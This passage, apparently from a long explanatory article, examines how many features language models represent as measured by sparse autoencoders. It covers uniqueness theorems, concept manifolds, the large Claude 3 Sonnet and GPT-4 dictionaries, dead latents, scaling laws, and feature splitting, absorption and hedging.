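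A milder version of the problem arises when one feature includes another. If "dog" never occurs without "animal", one can subtract part of the animal direction from the dog direction and compensate by activating the animal latent more strongly whenever a dog is present. Peng and colleagues note that both latents still activate on the same inputs. A count based on when latents activate could therefore be well defined in this case, even though the directions are not.

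### Evidence for discrete features

Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every atom, and they reconstruct activations imperfectly. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case. If a dictionary of *m* latents has sparsity matching *K* and close to the lowest possible error, it will contain every atom that is common enough compared with all the atoms outside the top *m* combined. This guarantee is weak. If the *i*-th most common atom occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*², the theorem guarantees only that a dictionary of a million latents will contain about the thousand most common atoms. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

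The theorem implies that dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different text, should agree on common features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents matched a direction in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median overlap was 1 per cent.

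This is good evidence that the dictionaries recover some structure that doesn't depend on their size or training text. It comes from embedding models, though, and Peng and colleagues leave the residual stream of a language model for future work. It also does little to establish the total number of atoms. Finding about 2,900 matched directions in a dictionary of 4,096 would be equally unsurprising whether the model had a hundred thousand atoms or a billion. Between the two models' largest dictionaries, about 11,000 latents matched at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5.

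### Circles and curves

Atoms are single directions, but some features may not be. Engels and colleagues, who reported the days-of-the-week circle in 2024, call a feature irreducibly multidimensional if it can't be separated into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. The circle meets this definition because its two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are usually both nonzero, and knowing one leaves only two possible values for the other.

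Counting the latents for a circle is harder than counting its dimensions. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point exactly if two may be active at once. If only one may be active, each latent has to cover an arc, and adding latents always helps. For activations spread evenly around the circle, with the best possible strengths, the error falls as follows:

| Latents around the circle | Average squared error, as a share of squared length |
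|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of latents and never reaches zero. If the activations sit at exactly seven points, one for each day, seven latents are enough. The same circle could therefore take four latents, seven, or as many as the dictionary has available.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines how autoencoders represent manifolds in practice, by which it means curved structures with few dimensions, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. An autoencoder captures a manifold if a small fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it, and shatters it if separate latents cover separate regions. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many partly redundant latents overlap.

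The researchers measured how many latents their Llama autoencoders needed to reconstruct manifolds for concepts such as years and colours. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, which is the sign of dilution. On the manifold for years, most autoencoders learned some latents that followed the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that followed the decade. Someone inspecting one of these latents would see a real pattern but miss the timeline. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, likewise warns in its May 2026 post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* that a single line gives only a partial view of a curved structure.

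Merging latents with similar decoder directions wouldn't correct the count. Latents for neighbouring parts of a manifold don't necessarily point in similar directions, and the researchers found that cosine similarity failed to group them correctly. Grouping latents by whether they activate together often or unusually rarely worked better. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers still regard this as a workaround, since latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

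Peng and colleagues think manifolds may be compatible with atoms. They show that correlations between the strengths of ordinary one-dimensional features can produce curved structures, and that small sets of latents reproduce the manifolds for dates and colours. On the other side, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that moving an activation smoothly along a manifold changes Llama's output smoothly. This shows that the model uses the curve, but a curve built from correlated atoms could have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't decide between the two descriptions.

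### Where additional latents go

If a manifold can absorb any number of latents, a larger dictionary might find few new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. Their model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy spaces at right angles. The *i*-th most common feature occurs with frequency *p*ᵢ, and giving it *n*ᵢ latents leaves an error that shrinks as a power of *n*ᵢ:

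*p*ᵢ ∝ *i*^−(1+α)

error on feature *i* ∝ *n*ᵢ^−β

total loss = *p*₁*n*₁^−β + *p*₂*n*₂^−β + …

The loss is lowest when one more latent would help every feature equally, which happens when *n*ᵢ is proportional to *i*^−(1+α)/(1+β). What follows depends on which exponent is larger. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size *m*. If β is smaller, the most common manifolds take a fixed share of the latents, however many there are, and

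features found ∝ *m*^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for instance, ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to keep the number of features found far below the number of latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was well below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

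Nobody knows whether real autoencoders behave like this. Michaud and colleagues estimated β at about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, and the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to at least 10,000. But when they let the strength of the feature vary as well as its position, which they consider more realistic, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They say this is probably the strongest argument against the problem arising.

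Their estimates of α are less reliable. They ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by activation frequency, and the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They took this to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7, but the slope in their model is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. Latents may also activate at different rates from the features they represent.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for latents with nearly parallel directions, as would be expected if a great many latents covered a manifold of few dimensions. They found few in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and in one dictionary they examined more closely, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead. The extreme case therefore looks unlikely for that model. The milder dilution in Llama could still inflate a count, because it doesn't require latents to be nearly parallel.

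### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a more basic objection in a 2024 essay, *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. He accepts that some directions correspond to concepts, but doubts that such features make up a model's whole computation and that a complete list of them would explain it. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that reliably brings its queen out early, although no part of it stores a rule to do so. The tendency is real and helps predict the program's moves, but it comes from how all the parts work together.

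A language model could have tendencies of this kind without a matching latent. The experiments by Peng and colleagues don't answer the objection, because dictionaries can agree on thousands of directions while the model computes some things in another form. Smith's argument doesn't show that language models are like the chess program, but if they are, even a perfect count of features would leave out part of what a model has learned.

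### Fixing a number by convention

Researchers could instead choose a rule that always returns a number. The principle of minimum description length picks the dictionary that allows the shortest complete record of the activations. For *T* tokens, with *b* bits for each number in the dictionary and *s* bits for each latent strength, a simple version is

total bits = *mdb* + *T* × L0 × (log₂ *m* + *s*) + bits for the remaining error

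The first term pays for the decoder directions, and the second records which latents are active and how strongly. (Peng and colleagues also use the phrase "description length", but they mean the number of active latents.)

Suppose each direction has *d* = 4,096 coordinates stored at *b* = 16 bits each, and the strength of each active latent takes *s* = 8 bits. Suppose also that doubling a dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768 latents reduces L0 from 50 to 45 with no change in the error. The extra directions take about 1.07 billion bits to store. Identifying a latent takes 14 bits in the smaller dictionary and 15 in the larger, so the record for each token shrinks from 50 × 22 = 1,100 bits to 45 × 23 = 1,035, a saving of 65. The larger dictionary therefore gives a shorter total description only if there are more than about 16.5 million tokens to record. If the features were discrete and finite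 in number, the preferred dictionary size should level off as the data grows. If they formed a manifold, the preferred size could keep rising as positions on it were recorded more precisely.

An effective count based on entropy takes an existing dictionary and gives less weight to latents that do little. If *q*ᵢ is latent *i*'s share of all activity, then

*H* = −(*q*₁ ln *q*₁ + *q*₂ ln *q*₂ + …)

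effective count = exp(*H*)

Four equally active latents give a count of 4. If one has 70 per cent of the activity and the others have 10 per cent each, the count is about 2.6. The formula treats every latent as a separate thing, so if one of four equal latents splits into two equal halves, the count rises to about 4.8 although the model hasn't changed. It also assumes that activity measures importance, so a feature that appears once in ten million tokens adds almost nothing to the count.

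Shi and colleagues propose the packing degree, the largest number of overlapping features that a reader can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. In their example of two rare features in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 for a ReLU reader and 0 for a linear reader that must recover more than half the variance.

| Convention | What it counts | What one must assume or choose |
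|---|---|---|
| Smallest sparse dictionary | The fewest latents that describe every activation exactly with fewer than 2*K* active | That atoms exist, occur in varied combinations and have distinct directions |
| Minimum description length | The latents in the dictionary with the shortest total record | Numerical precision, coding scheme and amount of data |
| Entropy | Latents weighted by their share of activity | That latents are separate things and activity reflects importance |
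| Packing degree | Recoverable features per dimension | The true directions, the type of reader and the accuracy required |

Only one of the four, the packing degree, counts features directly, and using it on a language model would require already knowing the features' directions.

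## Reported counts from large dictionaries

Theory doesn't predict the number of features, so the figures people quote come from large training projects. The best known are 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4. Both are dictionary sizes, which the researchers chose before training the autoencoders.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues published 90 dictionaries in October 2023, all for one-layer transformers with 512 MLP neurons. They focused on one with 4,096 latents. When they ran 100 million tokens through the model, 168 latents never activated. Another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million and looked unusual in other ways. The researchers set both groups aside, which left 3,636. One member of the team then scored a sample of 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which.

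Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the team, repeated the work on another one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues printed his comments with their paper. He found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder weights, and on one input 95 per cent of them activated together. A count that excluded only dead latents would include all of the rare ones. Merging latents with similar decoder directions wouldn't have removed them, because their decoder directions differed.

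*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first published in May 2024, describes three dictionaries for the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. The share of latents that never activated over 10 million tokens was about 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The "34 million" dictionary therefore had about 12 million latents that activated at least once, which is about 11 times as many as in the smallest dictionary, for 32 times the total number of latents.

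A month later, Gao and colleagues described a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. They used the same test of 10 million tokens and found 7 per cent of the latents dead. In other runs, without their measures against dead latents, the share reached 90 per cent. Their dictionary had about 15 million living latents, more than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which was twice the size. The two teams used different training methods on different models, and the methods alone can change the number of living latents several times over, so these counts don't show that GPT-4 has more features.

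| Model and site | Dictionary size | Dead latents | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, MLP neurons | 4,096 | 4% (over 100 million tokens) | One person scored 162 latents and neurons |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle of the residual stream | 1,048,576 | 2% (over 10 million tokens) | For the three dictionaries together: 50 random latents, selected examples, and whether latents matched named concepts |
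| The same | 4,194,304 | 35% | |
| The same | 33,554,432 | 65% | |
| GPT-4, late in the residual stream | 16 million | 7% (over 10 million tokens) | Researchers looked informally at random activations |

Later public collections, such as the two Gemma Scope releases, have many smaller dictionaries instead of one very large one. Llama Scope, a 2024 collection for Llama 3.1 8B, contains 256 autoencoders, half with 32,768 latents and half with 131,072. Together they have about 21 million latents, but this is not the number of features in Llama, because features repeat across layers and each site has both a small and a large dictionary trained on the same activations.

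### What a sample of latents can establish

Researchers cannot read millions of latents, so they inspect a random sample. This gives a reasonable estimate of the share that are interpretable, although a sample of 50 gives only a rough figure. Sampling is almost useless for finding out how many latents in the dictionary represent the same thing.

Suppose a dictionary of 10 million latents has ten latents for each feature, and so represents only a million features. A researcher who draws 50 latents at random has 1,225 pairs to compare. The chance that a given pair shares a feature is about nine in 10 million, so the chance that at least one pair does is about 0.1 per cent. The researcher would almost certainly see 50 different features and could easily conclude that the dictionary contains 10 million.

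Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough, a problem their totals don't reflect. Anthropic's researchers write in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they "don't have an estimate of how many features there are" in Claude 3 Sonnet. They think they quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer than exist, even in the one layer they studied.

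### When a silent latent counts as dead

A short calculation shows how strongly the length of the test affects the share of dead latents. If a latent activates on a proportion *p* of tokens, independently from one token to the next, then over *T* tokens

expected activations = *pT*

chance of silence = (1 − *p*)^*T* ≈ exp(−*pT*)

A latent that activates on average once in 100 million tokens would be expected to activate 0.1 times in a test of 10 million tokens, so in about 90 per cent of such tests it does not activate at all. In a test of a billion tokens, it would be expected to activate 10 times, and it almost always activates at least once.

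| How often the latent activates | Silent in 10 million tokens | Silent in 100 million | Silent in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million tokens | 0.005% | Almost never | Almost never |
| Once in 10 million | 37% | 0.005% | Almost never |
| Once in 100 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Once in 1 billion | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Real activations are not independent. A latent for an obscure village might activate ten times in an article about the village and nowhere else. If its overall rate is still one token in 100 million, such articles appear about once per billion tokens. The latent would then look dead in 99 per cent of tests of 10 million tokens and 37 per cent of tests of a billion.

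The shares in the earlier table are hard to compare because the tests differed in length. If the 292 very rare latents in the one-layer dictionary all activated about once in 10 million tokens, about 107 of them would probably also have looked dead in the shorter test used for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The dead share would then have risen from 4 to nearly 7 per cent.

A test of fixed length is also more likely to count live latents as dead in a larger dictionary. The activation frequencies of all the latents add up to L0, the average number active per token. With an L0 of 300, a latent in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet activates on average once in about 3,500 tokens, and one in the largest dictionary once in about 112,000. Most latents are rarer than these averages, because a few common ones account for much of the activity. Some of the 22 million "dead" latents in the largest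 dictionary may therefore have been rare rather than dead, and a longer test would have shown how many. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found few dead latents in a dictionary half as large.

A long test, however, counts uninterpretable latents as alive even if they activate only occasionally. Bricken and colleagues observed that more of their very rare latents died with further training, and they regarded many of those still active as dead in practice. Neither a short nor a long test separates rare features from occasional noise, so someone has to look at what each latent activates on.

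### Rare concepts and dictionary size

Some of the rare latents do represent rare concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a search for latents that match particular named things, which worked as follows:

1. Give the model a short phrase that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. Take the five latents that activate most strongly on the last token.
3. Have Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of each.
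4. Ask a person whether any of the explanations picks out the concept as the most important part.

The standard was fairly strict. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, while one for mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would barely pass.

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the search would miss a latent that ranked below the top five or had a poor explanation. The result is still good evidence that the dictionary lacks separate latents for many things the model has learned.

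The researchers then checked whether concepts that appear more often in text are more likely to have a latent. They used chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and chose names that are single words with few other meanings. They estimated frequency by searching for each name in text similar to the training data, which overcounts a few words such as "lead". Common concepts nearly always had a latent, rare ones usually didn't, and the larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

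A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This frequency was roughly one token in a million for the smallest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the largest. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have a separate one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

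Zipf's law may explain this, though the researchers call the explanation speculative. Under the law, the *n*-th most common item in many collections is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary learned the most common concepts first, doubling the number of concepts it held would halve the frequency of the rarest one.

This is the best evidence that larger dictionaries find things that smaller ones miss. But it covers only a few hundred single-word concepts that people had named in advance, and the pattern may not hold for grammar, reasoning or other things that are harder to name. The cause of the missing latents is also uncertain. The autoencoders' training text closely resembled Claude 3 Sonnet's, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other, and the experiment can't separate the effects of rarity in each.

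A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The model might represent the city in the same way, with no separate feature for it. In that case, a larger dictionary that gained a New York City latent would have a higher count without having found another feature of the model. Feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries divide existing latents into narrower ones, also raises the count.

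Finding rare concepts takes more text as well as more latents. If learning a feature takes a fixed number of examples, a dictionary with ten times as many latents needs about ten times as much text. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth in the text needed for GPT-4, with an exponent of 0.65, but point out that this can't continue indefinitely. At that rate, with a fixed number of latents active per token, each latent in a dictionary a thousand times larger would have about one-eleventh as many activations to learn from, and further growth would eventually leave almost none.

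### What the scaling laws measure

A scaling law describes how performance changes with more resources. Most are power laws, in which multiplying the resource by a fixed factor always reduces the error by the same proportion. Anthropic's researchers found that the training loss of their autoencoders fell roughly as a power law in computing power, provided they divided that power well between latents and training steps. As computing power increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The researchers used this result to choose how long to train the largest dictionary.

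Gao and colleagues fitted a law for TopK autoencoders that they trained on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped improving. If *m* is the dictionary size and *k* the number of latents active on each token, the share of variance left unexplained is approximately

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *m* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *m*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

For a fixed *k*, this reduces to a power law plus a constant:

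*k* = 32: unexplained share = 1.49 *m*^−0.163 + 0.199

*k* = 128: unexplained share = 2.14 *m*^−0.221 + 0.177

| Dictionary size | Unexplained with *k* = 32 | Unexplained with *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 35.6% | 27.7% |
| 16 million | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 19.9% |
| Unlimited | 19.9% | 17.7% |

The last two rows extend the formula well beyond any dictionary the researchers trained, so they show only what the formula implies. Even within the range the researchers studied, error falls slowly as latents are added. With *k* at 128, halving the part of the error that depends on *m* takes about 23 times as many latents.

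Nothing in the formula corresponds to a number of features. The error falls smoothly as *m* grows, without suddenly levelling off at a size where the dictionary contains every feature. One would expect a smooth fall if each new latent represented a rarer feature, but also if new latents merely covered a circle or another manifold more finely. A power law could fit either case, so a good fit doesn't distinguish between them.

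A larger dictionary can also convey more information through its choice of active latents, regardless of which features it has learned. Identifying one latent out of a million takes 20 bits, and one out of 16 million takes 24. With 128 latents active, the larger dictionary can use about 500 more bits to describe each token. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair, because larger dictionaries can reach a low error more easily.

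The constant doesn't measure how many features are missing either. The researchers weren't sure at first that the formula should have one, but it made the fit much better. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, which would be much harder for an autoencoder to reproduce. The constant also falls as *k* rises, so it depends on the autoencoder's settings as well as on GPT-4.

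They also trained autoencoders on smaller models from the same family. For the same *k*, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Larger models may well have more features, but their activations could also be harder to reconstruct for other reasons, and the error alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

The computation required limits how far anyone can extend these curves. Bricken and colleagues give the example of an MLP with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large. The encoder and decoder would each have 10 billion weights (10,000 × 1,000,000), for a total of 20 billion for a single layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

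### The error that remains

All these dictionaries leave part of the model's activations unexplained, and how much depends on the measure used. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained. For the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with reconstructions. The dictionary with 4,096 latents preserved 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, and one with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5 per cent.

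They warn against relying on these percentages, which are inflated by the same kind of zero baseline as the 98.2 per cent figure for GPT-4. In informal tests, they reached similarly high figures by training a transformer with a small MLP from scratch. They also expect a long tail of features, so each further gain would take more latents than the last.

A dictionary can have a small remaining error and still miss many features. If a feature appears on one token in 10 million and accounts for a tenth of the variance when it appears, leaving it out adds only a hundred-millionth to the unexplained share. If the errors simply add up, a dictionary could miss a million such features and lose 1 per cent of the variance. Missing a single feature of the same strength that appears on every tenth token would increase the error by the same amount.

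## Experiments that change dictionary size, sparsity or training text

The large projects differ in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of any single choice. Smaller experiments keep the language model fixed and change one setting at a time, so any difference between the dictionaries comes from that setting or from chance.

### Splitting and stitching

Bricken and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger dictionary on the same transformer. The smaller dictionary had one latent that activated on base64 text in general. The larger one had three in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII (ordinary characters written in base64).

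The larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet did more than split the smaller dictionaries' latents into finer ones. They also had latents for concepts that the smaller dictionaries lacked, such as particular chemical elements. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to distinguish latents that add new concepts from those that only describe what a smaller dictionary already covers in finer detail.

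Researchers trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream, each twice as large as the last, from 768 latents to 98,304. They used the same sparsity penalty and amount of web text for all eight. L0 stayed between 35 and 44, while the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

Their method, stitching, takes a latent from a larger dictionary and adds its contribution to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction. If the smaller dictionary leaves an error *e* = *h* − *ĥ*, and the borrowed latent contributes *u* (its strength times its decoder direction), then

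new squared error = ‖*e* − *u*‖² = ‖*e*‖² − 2*e*·*u* + ‖*u*‖²

When a latent added from the larger dictionary carries information that the smaller one missed, its contribution to the reconstruction, *u*, points the same way as part of the smaller dictionary's error, *e*, and the squared error falls. Leask and colleagues call this a novel latent. They call it a reconstruction latent when the smaller dictionary has already reconstructed that part of the activation. In that case *e*·*u* is close to zero, and the squared error rises by about ‖*u*‖² because the reconstruction now includes the same information twice.

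Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers sorted the latents by decoder direction. They counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below a cut-off, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 because latents below that value mostly reduced the error.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, or 43 per cent, had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of them activated on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary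 missed some information altogether.

The exact figure of 657 is less certain, because cosine similarity predicts the effect on the error imperfectly and Leask and colleagues chose the cut-off after exploring the results. They used a cut-off of 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, so a latent whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma. Chance differences between training runs probably explain only a small part of the 43 per cent, since 6 per cent of latents fell below 0.7 when Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size.

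The other 879 latents in the larger dictionary overlapped with latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues linked every pair with a cosine similarity above the cut-off and swapped each linked group as a whole. The swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger dictionary represented similar material with fewer active latents. Some groups were ordinary splits, in which one latent became two. In others, a single latent from the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, which splitting can't explain.

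### Combined latents

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate what may be happening. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one colour and one shape. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can reconstruct every input, and so can nine latents, one for each combination. If the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the activation for a blue square has length √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.

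| Dictionary | Latents active on a blue square | Strengths | L1 penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate latents | "Blue" and "square" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Nine combined latents | "Blue square" | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so the L1 penalty favours the nine combined latents, and so does any limit on the number of active latents. The higher count doesn't reflect anything new about the model. The difference in count grows quickly with the number of properties. Three properties with ten values each need 30 separate latents or 1,000 combined ones, and the L1 penalty is 3 with separate latents and 1.73 with combined ones.

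Combining colour and shape in one latent works less well if their strengths vary independently. With colour at strength 1 and shape at 0.5, the "blue square" latent's best reconstruction is 0.75 for each, which leaves a squared error of 0.125. The uniqueness theorem from Peng and colleagues also excludes the nine-latent dictionary, because its directions aren't distinct enough (blue square plus red circle equals blue circle plus red square). But ordinary training doesn't require the directions to be that distinct.

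The same geometry means that sorting latents by cosine similarity can misclassify combinations as novel. A latent that combines two equal parts at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the cut-off for GPT-2, but one that combines three has a cosine of 0.58 and would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary had a latent for every part. Some of the 657 could be such combinations, but not all, because adding only combinations would have increased the error.

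Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder expressed each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary as a sum of about four directions, drawn from a list of 2,304 that they call meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

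The meta-autoencoder explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. To check whether its breakdowns made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the matching latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20 per cent.

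These results show that many latents in the large dictionary can be broken down further, because their directions share parts that people can describe. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a 3,072-latent dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which suggests that the larger dictionary partly recombines what a smaller one contains.

These results don't show that the meta-latents are the model's basic units. The 45 per cent of variance they leave unexplained could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from another famous physicist. The matching test would rarely detect this loss, because the wrong answers were random latents, and "science" alone would often be enough to identify Einstein. The researchers also chose the number of meta-latents, 2,304, and a third autoencoder might break them down further. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives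 a complete list of indivisible features, and they are uncertain whether such a list exists.

### Absorption

Combining features can also make the remaining latents less reliable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with spelling, where every word has a known first letter. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words and trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify each letter from the model's activations. They then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the latents that best matched the probes.

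One dictionary had a latent that seemed to represent words starting with S. It activated on most such words but not on "short", although the probe for "starts with S" classified that word correctly. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's cosine. But it activated about five times as strongly as the S latent, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

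Chanin and colleagues checked whether Gemma used this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S. When they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed information about the first letter along with the word.

A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose 20 per cent of inputs start with S but aren't "short", and 5 per cent are "short". Suppose also that both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions of length 1.

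| Dictionary | L1 penalty for other S words | L1 penalty for "short" | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents active on "short" | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| S absorbed into "short" | 1 | 1.41 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, so the sparsity penalty gives the one with the misleading S latent the lower loss. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four artificial features. It learned all four correctly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the latent for the second did not activate when both were present. A BatchTopK autoencoder did the same in a similar test without any L1 penalty, because absorption lets it use one of its limited number of active latents to represent something else.

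The effect also occurs when the features are not perfectly nested. When the more specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general feature's latent still activated on inputs containing both, but at only about two-thirds of its usual strength.

Some splitting does little harm compared with absorption, which leaves gaps that nobody would predict from reading a latent's description. In another Gemma dictionary, one latent activated on words starting with a capital L and another on words starting with a lowercase L. Someone who found both could combine them to detect words starting with L in either case.

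To measure how often absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Find the latent that best identifies a letter. Add further latents as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (The F1 score combines how often the latents are right when active with how many cases they catch.)
2. Take the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are silent.
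3. Estimate how much each active latent affects the model's answer.
4. Record an absorption if the most influential latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and a clear lead over the next.

absorption rate = absorptions ÷ tokens that the probe classifies correctly

Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and it rose as L0 fell. It also varied widely from letter to letter. The method probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent activates weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point Gemma has moved information about the letter to a later token.

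Absorption makes it hard to count the latents that represent one feature. For "starts with S", the count could be one, or one plus the number of word latents that have absorbed it.

### Hedging

A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but its latents can mix features that tend to occur together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has room for only one of two such features, the latent for that feature also includes part of the other, because this reduces the reconstruction error.

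In one of their examples, the dictionary has a single latent. A general feature occurs alone on 30 per cent of inputs and together with a specific one on 10 per cent, and the other inputs contain neither. If the encoder row equals the decoder direction and there is no offset, the squared errors are:

| Decoder direction | General feature alone | Both features | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
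| General feature only: (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Best mixture: (0.96, 0.29) | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent never reconstructs an input perfectly, but its average error is 30 per cent lower. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't correct the mixture, because the latent activates on the same inputs either way. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative component of the missing feature.

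Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to a copy of it, and trained both versions further on the same text to measure hedging. If the old latents contained parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the new latents represented those features. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. They found hedging at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents, with much more at 4,096 and below.

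In one trial, researchers added a single latent, which came to represent web-page code for loading style sheets. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute that appears mainly in such code. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore change what its existing latents represent.

### Too few or too many active latents

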